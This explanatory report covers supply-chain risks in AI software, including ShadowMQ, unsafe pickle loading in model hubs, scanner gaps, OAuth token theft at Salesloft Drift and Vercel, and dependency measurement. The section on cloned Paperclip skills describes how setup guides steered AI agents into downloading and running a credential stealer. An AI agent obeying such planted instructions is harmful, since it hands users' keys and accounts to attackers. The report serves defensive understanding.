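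OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges security reviews of open-source software, calls this kind of problem a "responsibility gap". OSTIF notes in *BADHOST* (2026) that if Starlette's maintainer had declined to change the framework, thousands of projects would each have had to protect themselves. One fix in Starlette could protect all of them once they installed it. Many were slow to install it, and OSTIF published further details because it kept finding vulnerable services online.

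### ShadowMQ

Starlette appears by name in a full list of LiteLLM's nested packages, so LiteLLM's users could look up the warning and install the new version. This doesn't work when a programmer has copied source code from another project, because the list doesn't show the copied code. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that an unsafe way of receiving messages had spread through copied code among several programs that serve language models. It named the pattern ShadowMQ.

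Large models often need several processors or machines, so the parts of a serving program must exchange messages. The affected programs did this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message from a network socket and rebuilds the object inside it with pickle. As with a pickled model file, the sender chooses which function runs during loading. The programs did not check who was connecting to their sockets, so anyone who could reach one could run code on the server.

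Oligo's researchers first found this flaw in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, a set of tools for building applications on Meta's Llama models. According to The Hacker News (2025), Meta fixed it in October 2024 by replacing pickle with a method based on JSON. JSON is a text format that holds data and cannot make the receiving program call a function.

According to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ*, the researchers then found the same or nearly the same code in four tools that do broadly the same job: vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and Modular Max Server. They also found it in Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project. DigiconAsia lists the CVE numbers and most of the fixes.

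| Project | CVE number | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Fixed in version 0.0.41, October 2024 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Still present in the older "V0" engine |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Fixed after Oligo reported it |
| SGLang | None | Partly fixed |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | Not fixed |

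The evidence of copying is strong for some of these projects. Sharma reports that Oligo Security found whole files that matched, sometimes line for line, and that some of the copies still had a comment at the top such as "Adapted from vLLM". Programmers add such comments to credit the original openly, and licences often require them to.

The evidence that the code originally came from Meta is weaker. A comment crediting vLLM shows that a file came from vLLM, but not where vLLM's developers got the idea. The unsafe function is part of ZeroMQ's standard Python library, so two programmers could have chosen it independently. Oligo found the flaw in Meta's code first, but that doesn't mean Meta's programmers wrote the code first. The code's origin matters little to a company that runs one of these servers, which mainly needs to know whether someone has fixed its copy.

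### Why Meta's fix did not reach the others

Security tools generally match a warning to a package by name and version. The warning about Meta's code applies to Llama Stack before version 0.0.41. A tool that checks a vLLM server finds vLLM but not Llama Stack, so it reports nothing. Updating every package would not have helped either, because the newest vLLM contained the unsafe code until vLLM's own developers dealt with it.

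Someone therefore had to read each project's source code, recognise the pattern and report it again. Each project then had to write its own fix instead of copying Meta's, because its programmers had changed the surrounding code and were sending different kinds of messages. Replacing pickle also takes some thought, since it can store almost any Python object and JSON can't. More than a year after Meta's fix, several of the other projects' fixes were still unfinished.

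| How outside code gets in | Example | In the dependency list? | How a correction arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a separate package | Starlette under LiteLLM | Yes | The user installs the new Starlette |
| Bundled in another package | FFmpeg in OpenCV | No | OpenCV's publishers rebuild it, then the user updates OpenCV |
| Copied as source code | vLLM's code in other servers | No | Each project edits its own copy |

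Copying does have an advantage against the attacks of 2026. A project that copies 50 lines from a library does not install the library's next release, so an attacker who steals the library's publishing token can't use it to get into that project. The copied lines are in effect pinned permanently, but a scanner usually can't report that they have become unsafe, as it still can with a pinned package. A comment that names the source file and exact version makes a later search much easier, but somebody still has to think of searching.

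### Default settings and exposed servers

To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker must get a message to a server. Companies may be at risk even if they keep their internal servers off the internet.

For ShadowMQ this is mostly right, at least for initial access. The sockets carry messages between parts of one system, and no outsider needs to connect to them. Avi Lumelsky, who wrote Oligo's report, accepts that programs can use pickle safely where outsiders can't reach them, but Sharma quotes him as calling it "far from fine" on an open network. An attacker who got into the network another way, such as through a malicious release of LiteLLM, could still use an open socket to reach the machines that run the models.

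LiteLLM's developers similarly say that most deployments were safe from the flaw in its access check, because companies usually put another system, such as a load balancer or a filtering service, between the gateway and the internet. Many of these systems reject a false host name before the request reaches LiteLLM. The developers give no figure for "most", and a company would have to check its own setup to know whether it was protected.

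Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that the security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 publicly reachable LiteLLM servers and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key at all. An attacker could use the features meant for key holders on these servers without exploiting Starlette's flaw. The scan covered only servers already on the internet, so it doesn't measure how many of all LiteLLM servers are exposed.

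Requiring a key was not always enough. Wiz also found that vulnerable versions of LiteLLM accepted a made-up token on the route used for MCP connections, and it confirmed the problem on hundreds of public servers. The flaw, CVE-2026-59822, is in LiteLLM's own code rather than in a dependency. CISA added it to its catalogue on 2 September, the same day as Starlette's.

Attackers look for such servers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoys that imitated LiteLLM and other AI software. They came under sustained attack throughout the 90 days, sometimes with tools adapted to the particular program. Decoys are exposed on purpose, so these attacks don't show how many real companies were harmed. eSecurity Planet reports that Microsoft has documented real break-ins involving LiteLLM and two other AI programs, RAGFlow and Kestra. The intruders stole credentials and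 used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency.

The vLLM flaw, by contrast, could have put a company at risk even if its vLLM server was not exposed. Suppose a company runs a public website where customers can ask questions about a video. The website accepts a link from a stranger and passes it to a vLLM server on the internal network, which downloads and decodes the video, as the company intended. The attacker never connects to vLLM directly, and at the server's firewall the traffic would look like a normal request from the company's own website. The full attack would be harder this way, since the website might not pass vLLM's error message, with its memory address, back to the attacker, but the flaw in the decoder would remain. OX Security recommended that operators who could not update at once consider turning off the video model.

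## Downloaded models and agent skills

Models and agent skills are harder to keep track of than installed packages such as vLLM or LiteLLM, whose versions a company can at least look up. A program may download a model each time it starts, and an AI agent may install a skill (a folder of instructions and scripts) during a task. Both can bring in outside code long after the company has reviewed its software.

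### Two ways a model can run code

Programmers get most public models from Hugging Face, a site that hosted about 2.1 million of them in January 2026. Each model has its own repository, a folder of files with a recorded history. If the model file is a pickle, loading it can run code that its maker chose. The repository may also contain ordinary Python files, which the user's program downloads and runs when it loads the model.

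A model repository may include Python files because a new design needs new code, and publishing it with the model's numbers means users don't have to write it themselves. A model of a standard design needs only its numbers, since the user's library already has the code that does the calculations. Transformers, a popular library for loading models, runs code from the repository only if the programmer turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code can then do anything on the machine that the user's own programs can do.

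Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total, with code that runs when a model is loaded. They ran four security scanners on this code, and the scanners reported nothing. That doesn't show the code is safe, because these scanners mostly check saved model files, not the Python files next to them.

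In May 2026 somebody copied the page of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and added a script that installed a credential stealer on Windows machines. The copy reached Hugging Face's list of trending models with more than 200,000 downloads, according to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer. Glitchwire reports that HiddenLayer suspected the attackers had inflated the count. Downloading the files did no harm unless the user also ran the script.

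Datasets can carry code too. In July 2026 attackers broke into Hugging Face's systems with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how the company processed uploads, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. One flaw was in a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

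### Where flagged models end up

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied what happens to risky models after a scanner flags them. They counted a model as vulnerable if it appeared in Insights DB, a database kept by the security company Protect AI, whose scanner checks models on Hugging Face. In January 2026 the database listed 16,977 such models. Some had files that could run code during loading. Others had unsafe operations that run when the model is in use, or a backdoor that changes the model's answers when a particular input appears.

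This definition does not depend on intent, so a flagged file may be an attack or may use a risky feature for an ordinary purpose.

The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of each flagged model. They then looked for the models in published packages, in other models and in Spaces, the public web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

| Where the model turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
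|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models trained further from a flagged one | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The most common name belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests, so many of the references are probably harmless. The second most common name is a more realistic example. It belongs to a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, which has over 655,000 downloads and is named in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Others have trained 24 models from it, and only four of those had switched to a safer file format.

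One of the 449 repositories belongs to Activepieces, an office automation tool distributed as container images. The model's name appears in a plugin that connects to Hugging Face, so the model may well run on Hugging Face's computers, with no copy in the images. Nguyen and colleagues nonetheless treat this as a case of the model spreading into production software.

As the researchers acknowledge, the study's totals have the same weakness, because a model's name in the code does not prove that the program ever loads it. The search also missed private projects and names that a program puts together while running. The researchers looked only for flagged names, so their figures don't measure what share of AI projects use a flagged model.

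### How developers loaded them

To see what programs did with these models, the researchers excluded test files and kept 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories. They turned each file into a graph tracing where the model's name went, then used software to find recurring patterns. Usually the name went into a loading function, either directly or through a variable. None of the recurring patterns included a check that the model file was the expected one, such as comparing its fingerprint with a known value. Some programs tested a condition before loading, but only for practical reasons, for example to see whether the model file was already on disk.

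A flagged pickle is dangerous only if the program opens it with a function that lets it run code. The researchers compared each model's flaw with how the program loaded the model, for the frameworks where this mattered most. They found 554 relevant places in the code and judged 553 of them vulnerable. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard against malicious pickles. In another 261, a safeguard existed but the programmer had left it out or switched it off. The other 20 involved unsafe operations in Keras and TensorFlow models. Separately, the researchers found 48 places where the program turned on trust_remote_code.

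The figure of 553 probably overstates the number of places where an attack would work, because some safeguards are on by default even when the code doesn't mention them. Keras, a library for building models, has a "safe mode" that is on unless the programmer disables it, yet the study counted 16 uses of Keras as vulnerable because the code did not mention safe mode. PyTorch made its restricted loader the default in version 2.6, so the danger of a PyTorch call that omits the setting depends on the installed version. These defaults don't affect the finding that nobody checked the file's identity.

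### What safer file formats prevent

The main alternative to pickle is safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. A safetensors file can't make the loading program call a function, so it can't be used to run an attacker's code the way a pickle file can. But the user still needs code that defines the model. A repository can provide its numbers in safetensors and still require the user to turn on trust_remote_code to run that code.

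Other formats are designed to save the whole model safely, including its structure. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined two of them, Keras's own format and Skops, which stores models made with the scikit-learn library. Both describe the model in JSON, which cannot run code by itself, but the researchers found six flaws that let a model file run an attacker's code.

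The vulnerabilities came from how the libraries processed the JSON. Keras read the name of each part of the model and fetched the matching Python object without properly checking that it was a model part, so a file could name an ordinary function that runs commands. After Keras restricted the names to trusted modules, the researchers used functions inside Keras to turn safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored safe mode, without a warning, for files in its older format. In Skops, the security check and the loader read different parts of the file, so a file could pass the check and still load something the check had not examined.

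Keras and Skops have fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regarded Keras's safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code," the team wrote. Digregorio and colleagues consider ONNX, a format that limits a model to a fixed list of operations, much harder to abuse. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), however, lists ONNX among the formats into which an attacker can insert code.

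### What Hugging Face's scanners caught

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the most severe result as a label. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited their six flaws, along with ordinary Keras models for comparison. The flaws had been public for several weeks by then. The table gives some of the results.

| Uploaded file | Malicious? | Label |
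|---|---|---|
| Keras file that names a system function | Yes | Unsafe |
| Pickle with a Skops file name | Yes | Unsafe |
| Two Skops files that get past its security check | Yes | Safe |
| Keras file with a harmless custom function | No | Unsafe |
| Keras file with no custom function | No | Safe |

The two Skops files got the "Safe" label because none of the scanners supported the format. One scanner reported no issue even though it had no rules for Skops. The scanners may have improved since 2025, but a label that does not distinguish "checked and clean" from "unable to check" will mislead people whenever a new format appears.

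Such labels affect how safe people feel loading a model. The researchers surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. When the researchers showed them Keras code with safe mode off, 44 worried that the model might run code, compared with only eight when safe mode was on.

### Agent skills

A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, with written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a task. It may also contain scripts and other documents. The agent reads the instructions when it needs them and can run the scripts or install other software. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Li, Guo and colleagues collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, a public skill library, in March 2026. About 44% contained executable code.

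An agent skill that contains only plain text can still be unsafe. An agent that can run commands may follow a written instruction to download a program and run it with the user's permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that skills are not isolated from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can use any account the agent is logged in to.

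Such instructions don't stand out, because honest authors write them too. Li and colleagues found 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky installation commands in SKILL.md files as in the skills' installation scripts. A scanner that checked only the scripts would miss most of these commands.

### The cloned Paperclip skills

Paperclip is a popular AI tool whose developers publish skills for it. In July 2026 an attacker copied the whole project into a GitHub account with a nearly identical name. The copied skills then appeared on skills.sh, a directory run by the cloud company Vercel. The dates below come from *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by Zenity Labs, whose security researchers found the campaign.

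| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker creates the lookalike account and copies the project |
| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still identical to the genuine ones |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code to the project's server, but not to the skills |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup guide to the skills |
| 13 and 20 July | The attacker publishes two malicious packages on PyPI |
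| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills among those trending on skills.sh |
| 2 August | Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove them |

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in the setup guide, which an agent would open only if it had to install or start Paperclip. The guide told the agent to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. It also called the attacker's copy the only supported version and warned against the genuine package.

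The skills also referred to one another. For example, the skill for managing a board had its own copy of the setup guide but also sent the agent to the general Paperclip skill, which pointed to another copy. An attacker can use such links to lead an agent from one skill to a harmful command stored elsewhere. These links are nested dependencies written in ordinary sentences, and no installer or lockfile records them.

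The downloaded program looked in more than 100 places for login keys, cloud credentials, publishing tokens and the settings of AI coding tools. It sent whatever it found to the attacker.

Researchers reported the first PyPI package in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed up for 22 days after the attacker made them malicious. PyPI has many outsiders who check new packages as they appear. According to skills.sh, partner companies audit the skills in its directory, but it excludes a skill only if the skill fails every audit. Skills.sh also says it cannot guarantee that skills are safe.

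### What 1.7 million installs means

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* gave the Paperclip family "1.7 million downloads" in its headline. Zenity Labs reported more than 1.7 million installs in total across the family, and warned that these are not separate users.

skills.sh's *Privacy* page explains the count. When somebody installs a skill with the standard tool, the tool sends an anonymous record, and skills.sh removes repeats only within the same hour. A build server that installs a skill every morning therefore adds about 30 installs a month. Users who turn the records off don't appear at all.

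People also seem to have installed the skills as a set. On 11 July the leading skill had 7,800 installs and all six together had 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Several of the later counts were nearly 300,000 each. If most installations included all six skills, the 1.7 million would come from roughly 280,000 installations of the set, made by fewer people. Some of those people installed the skills before 11 July, when the files were still clean.

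After a malicious skill was installed, the agent still had to follow the setup guide or run the attacker's copy of Paperclip before the stealer would run. Zenity Labs ran the skills in an isolated environment and saw the attacker's server deliver a working stealer. The report names no victims and says their number is unknown. It advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and replacing credentials whenever the owner can't rule that out.

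There were other cases besides the Paperclip clones. Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills, including one that was installed more than 250,000 times over several months. Zenity was launching a service that tests skills by running them, so it had an interest in showing that other methods fail. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a separate operation with more than 800 GitHub repositories that posed as skills or MCP servers.

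### Why scanners struggle with skills

Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested four scanners that public skill collections use. The best scanner missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Because malicious skills are rare, most of the skills it flags would be harmless. An earlier study of 98,380 public skills reported 157 malicious ones, and Yang and colleagues could confirm 95 of these, or about one in a thousand of the skills studied.

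At that rate, a collection of 100,000 skills would include 100 malicious ones. The scanner would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 17,800 harmless skills, so only about one warning in 190 would be correct. People soon learn to ignore warnings that are almost always wrong. On ClawHub, one scanner recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills it checked.

False alarms often arose because a skill did something sensitive for a good reason, such as reading a password to log in to a service. The researchers could not examine the scanners on skills.sh because the code is not public, so their results don't show how well those scanners should have done against the Paperclip clones.

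### Components that change after approval

Even a perfect scanner would have passed the Paperclip skills on 5 July, because they were still harmless copies. Six days later, the same names on the same page led to malicious instructions. Security specialists call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use, because the approval covered the files as they were on one day but users kept installing whatever the names pointed to.

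Downloaded models can also change after a company has reviewed them. Suppose a company reads the Python code in a model's repository, finds nothing wrong and turns on trust_remote_code. Unless the company's program specifies a revision, it will normally use the newest one. If an attacker later takes over the publisher's account and changes the code, the company's server may download the new code the next time it starts, and trust_remote_code will still be on.

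Pinning a download to its commit hash, which identifies one exact state of a repository on Hugging Face or GitHub, prevents later changes to the repository from affecting the program. A version label or branch name gives less protection, as Trivy's users found in March. Hugging Face recommends pinning to a commit hash, but Nguyen and colleagues note that nothing enforces it.

Tools for skills are starting to offer something similar. The lockfile described in skills.sh's *npx-skills* records each skill's source and a fingerprint of its contents, which is enough to detect a change. Rosie, another skill manager, also records the commit hash. But according to Astro's *docs/lockfile*, updating a "pinned" skill in Rosie keeps the label the user chose and refreshes the hash. If that label is a branch or a movable tag, an update can still bring in different instructions.

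Pinning would have protected anyone who installed the Paperclip clones before 11 July and later updated them. People who first installed them after that date would have pinned the malicious revision, so they needed to notice that the account name was wrong.

Pinning also doesn't cover what a component fetches while it runs, such as the program that agents following the Paperclip setup guide would download. Model developers also write code that fetches files, usually with no bad intent. One tool that Siddiq and colleagues used gave 3,803 warnings about code in Hugging Face repositories that unsafely downloads more files from the site. A reviewer therefore has to trace these downloads and pin them too, or run the model or skill in an environment that can't reach unapproved addresses and holds no credentials worth stealing.

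## Salesloft Drift and other connected services

Customers of a hosted service have no package, model file or skill to inspect or pin. Drift, which belongs to the sales software company Salesloft, is a hosted AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. In August 2025, attackers used the standing access that many companies had given Drift. They did not need to run any code on those companies' machines.

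### How a service gets access

Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, a hosted database where companies keep records of their clients, sales and support requests. Such connections usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets people give one service access to their account at another without sharing a password, as FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) explains. (FINRA regulates American brokerage firms.) When an employee approves the connection, Salesforce issues Drift tokens that let it read or change whatever the approval covers.

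The service usually has two kinds of token. It sends an access token, which soon expires, with each request, and uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the employee again. Refresh tokens often last up to 90 days, according to Oasis Security's *The Gainsight - Salesforce OAuth Incident*. As in LiteLLM's October attack, two-factor login does not stop someone who steals these tokens.

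### From GitHub to the customers' tokens

Salesloft hired the security company Mandiant to investigate and published Mandiant's findings in its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account. They downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user, set up automated jobs and copied secrets kept in environment variables. They then got into Drift's account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took the OAuth tokens that customers had given Drift. Mandiant dates the start of the intrusion to 22 March, 139 days before the first known theft of customers' Salesforce data.

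In September 2025, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or moved from there to AWS. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) offers an explanation for the move to AWS. Salesloft kept deployment secrets, the credentials for installing software on its servers, in GitHub, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account could also get into AWS. This fits Mandiant's finding that the attackers copied secrets.

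The drawing shows the chain for one victim, Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites. Each item depends on the one below it.

```
Cloudflare's client       pastes a key into a support request
└── Cloudflare            keeps support requests in Salesforce
    └── Drift             has access to Cloudflare's Salesforce data
        └── AWS           stores Drift's tokens
            └── GitHub    stores secrets that open the AWS account
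```

Cloudflare chose Drift but had no say in where Salesloft kept its secrets. SpecterOps suspects that most customers saw Drift as just another approved Salesforce app and never realised that their data was only as safe as Salesloft's cloud account.

### What the attackers took

From 8 to 18 August 2025, the attackers exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group. They then searched the data for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that they mainly wanted credentials they could use for further break-ins. The attackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself.

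Cloudflare (2025) used logs to reconstruct the attack on its Salesforce account. The attackers first logged in on the evening of 12 August. Over the next few days they counted the records, studied how the support team worked and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

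Cloudflare doesn't ask clients to send passwords or keys in support requests, but some had done so. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, with no sign that anyone had misused them. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attackers tested a Cloudflare token, which was invalid. Cloudflare thinks the token may have come from another Drift customer. If so, the attackers were already using one victim's records to try to get into another company's systems.

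Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, which is an estimate of exposure rather than a count of thefts. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) gives a similar number, up to 700, for the victims of a year-long campaign in which attackers also tricked employees into approving a fake app.

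Salesloft at first said, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them to read a very small number of email accounts. Elastic, a search software company, found one exposed email account even though its Salesforce data was safe and nobody had told it that it was affected. A company that relied on Salesloft's first notice could have stopped checking too soon.

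### The same method at Gainsight and Klue

Gainsight, which also makes software that connects to Salesforce, was one of the companies caught in the Drift attack. From late October 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Gainsight to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google estimated that this may have affected more than 200 accounts. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies affected* traces the attack to the Drift theft. Denis Calderone, an executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025), compared the sequence to "a Russian nesting doll". The attackers could plausibly have used credentials they collected in August to get into Gainsight, but that link is less certain than the two thefts.

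In June 2026 the sales intelligence company Klue was broken into in a very similar way. An attacker with a stolen GitHub token added code to the part of Klue's service that manages connections, and used it to collect customers' OAuth tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and warned Klue the next day, according to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026). FINRA names more than a dozen affected organisations, several of them security companies, including Snyk and Recorded Future. The investigators could not determine how the attacker got the GitHub token. Klue has since stopped using that kind of token.

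### Vercel: one employee and "Allow All"

An employee can connect a company to an outside service without the company buying anything. In June 2025 a small company, Context.ai, released office tools whose AI agents could act in a user's other accounts. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, the cloud company that runs skills.sh, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a search of its contracts would not have found the connection. Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access.

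In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its AWS account. It hired investigators, told one customer that it was affected, and shut the product down. It did not learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. Google issued those tokens and decides whether to accept them, so shutting down Context.ai's servers would not have cancelled any copies the intruder had. Trend Micro traces the break-in to a credential-stealing program that infected Context.ai in about February. Neither Context.ai's statement nor Vercel's mentions the infection.

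According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then used the access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, and through it the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables. Vercel customers can mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. The attacker read only variables without this mark, but some of these may have held database passwords or keys to other services. Vercel warned customers to replace such keys before deleting a project, because deleting the project would not cancel them.

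Vercel also publishes npm packages. It checked them with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and found that the attacker had not tampered with any. A customer could therefore have used only clean, pinned packages and still lost its keys.

### Mixpanel: exposed data about OpenAI's users

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website for its API, the interface through which other companies' programs call OpenAI's models. Mixpanel detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages on 8 November 2025, according to its *Our response to a recent security incident*. The next day, it learned that an attacker had exported customer data, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). OpenAI received the affected data 16 days later, on 25 November, and published a notice the next day.

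The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, account numbers, and browser and operating system details. It did not include conversations, requests to the models, passwords, API keys or payment details, so OpenAI did not advise users to replace their keys. The main danger was phishing, since an attacker who knows someone's name and OpenAI account number can impersonate OpenAI more convincingly in messages.

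The first notice described those affected as API users. On 19 December, OpenAI added a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent help requests or logged in to the API website. OpenAI had already notified these users along with everyone else. It stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its suppliers' security.

### When exposed data becomes access

| Supplier breached | Who was affected | Did attackers enter their systems? |
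|---|---|---|
| Drift | Cloudflare | Yes, its Salesforce account |
| Drift | Cloudflare's clients | No sign of it, but the attackers had some of their keys |
| Context.ai | Vercel | Yes, an employee's account and internal systems |
| Context.ai | Vercel's customers | The attacker may have had keys to their systems |
| Mixpanel | OpenAI and its users | No, the attacker took data held by Mixpanel |

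Only the attacks on Cloudflare and Vercel clearly fit the definition of initial access, because the attackers used a supplier's access to enter another company's systems. The Mixpanel breach exposed information about OpenAI's users without giving the attacker a way into OpenAI.

Cloudflare's clients and Vercel's customers are harder to classify. Like OpenAI's users, they only had data exposed, but a stolen database password may let an attacker in immediately, whereas a stolen email address only helps the attacker try to deceive its owner. After a supplier's breach, customers therefore need to know exactly which fields the attackers took and whether anyone had typed a key into one of them.

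### What a list of packages leaves out

Cloudflare's link to Drift was a permission stored in Salesforce, and Vercel's link to Context.ai was one stored in Google's systems. OpenAI sent data to Mixpanel. Even a perfect lockfile would not record that Drift could read Cloudflare's support cases.

A company can record these links in a register of connected applications. The register needs to show who approved each application, which data it can reach, what kind of credential it uses and how to cut it off. Much of this information is already in the administration pages of services such as Salesforce and Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations. After its breach, Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's app so that other companies could check whether their employees had approved it. A company with an up-to-date register could make this check in minutes. In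 July 2026, SC Media reported that Microsoft had improved its tools for finding connected apps, analysing their permissions and scoring their risk.

The services that a vendor itself relies on are harder to record. A Salesforce administrator can see that Drift has access, but not where Drift stores its tokens. Context.ai's agents reached users' accounts through another outside service, which Context.ai's statement does not name. A Vercel employee who read the approval screen carefully might still not have known about that service.

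Some suppliers publish a list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data for them. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft announced three new subprocessors for Drift and its other services: Confluent's data-streaming service, the Ada chatbot, and 1mind, whose AI product is to replace Drift. A list saved in January would have been out of date within weeks. GitHub might not have appeared on such a list, because Salesloft used it for code rather than customer data.

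For now, companies mostly trace these links by asking their suppliers. After the Drift attack, the security company Sophos (2025) contacted the suppliers it used that had connections to Drift. When Sophos published its notice on 3 September, Salesforce and 6sense had confirmed that they were unaffected, but Sophos was still waiting for an answer about Eloqua, a marketing service. FINRA similarly told brokerage firms to find out whether they or their important suppliers used Klue.

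### Limiting what a stolen token can do

The attackers tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, a login software company that used Drift. The account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, and the attempts failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this restriction the most important control that prevented a breach. Okta could use it because genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses.

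Few companies had done the same. CyberScoop explains that somebody has to set up these restrictions by hand, using information from every supplier, and Okta notes that many hosted services don't offer them. The restrictions also wouldn't stop an attacker who sent requests from the supplier's own servers.

Okta also recommends DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key held by the program that requested it. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, but one who controls the supplier's servers might be able to take the key too.

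Narrow permissions limit the damage a stolen token can do. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the stolen credential could also export the text of its support cases. If Drift could have worked with permission only to add new contacts, the credential would not have exposed those cases. Sophos used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce. Vercel could have blocked employees from granting "Allow All" to an unreviewed app. Similarly, LiteLLM could have given its agents fewer rights than an owner has.

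Short-lived access tokens offer limited protection against this kind of attack. The attackers exported Cloudflare's data four and a half days after they first logged in, so a one-hour token would have expired long before. But the Drift attackers also stole refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens. And since the export took about three minutes, a faster attacker could have finished within the hour. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week, which would shorten a similar intrusion but might not prevent it.

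Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days after the attackers had taken Cloudflare's data and three days before anyone told Cloudflare. This stopped further use of the tokens but did not cancel the passwords and keys in the exported records. Salesloft also could not revoke the ordinary API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services. Those customers had to cancel each key at the service itself, and without a register they could easily have missed one.

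Removing a connection as soon as nobody needs it avoids much of this work. Secureworks, a security company owned by Sophos, shut down its Drift account and all associated connections in April 2025, four months before the attackers began using customers' tokens.

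## How common nested vulnerabilities are in AI projects

Known flaws are common in the packages that AI projects rely on. About three quarters of the projects in one 2025 study, and half of those in another, used or allowed at least one package version with a published flaw. Attackers could probably break into far fewer of these projects. When researchers checked agent skills in 2026, an attacker's input could reach the flaw in only 3% of the affected skills.

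### How researchers measure exposure

The usual measures are the depth of the dependency tree, the share of projects with a known flaw, and the delay before somebody fixes it.

Depth is the number of steps on the longest path from a project down to a package that has no dependencies. In this simplified example, the longest path runs through the agent framework, LiteLLM and FastAPI to Starlette, so the depth is four.

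```
assistant
├── agent framework
│   └── LiteLLM
│       ├── httpx
│       └── FastAPI
│           └── Starlette
└── OpenCV
```

The measured depth depends on which packages are counted. FastAPI and Starlette are general web software, so counting only AI packages would end the chain at LiteLLM, at a depth of two. Bundled libraries, such as OpenCV's copy of FFmpeg, do not add to the depth.

The share of projects found to have a known flaw also depends on how many packages the researchers check. Other things being equal, a study that follows every nested dependency should find more affected projects than one that stops at the first layer.

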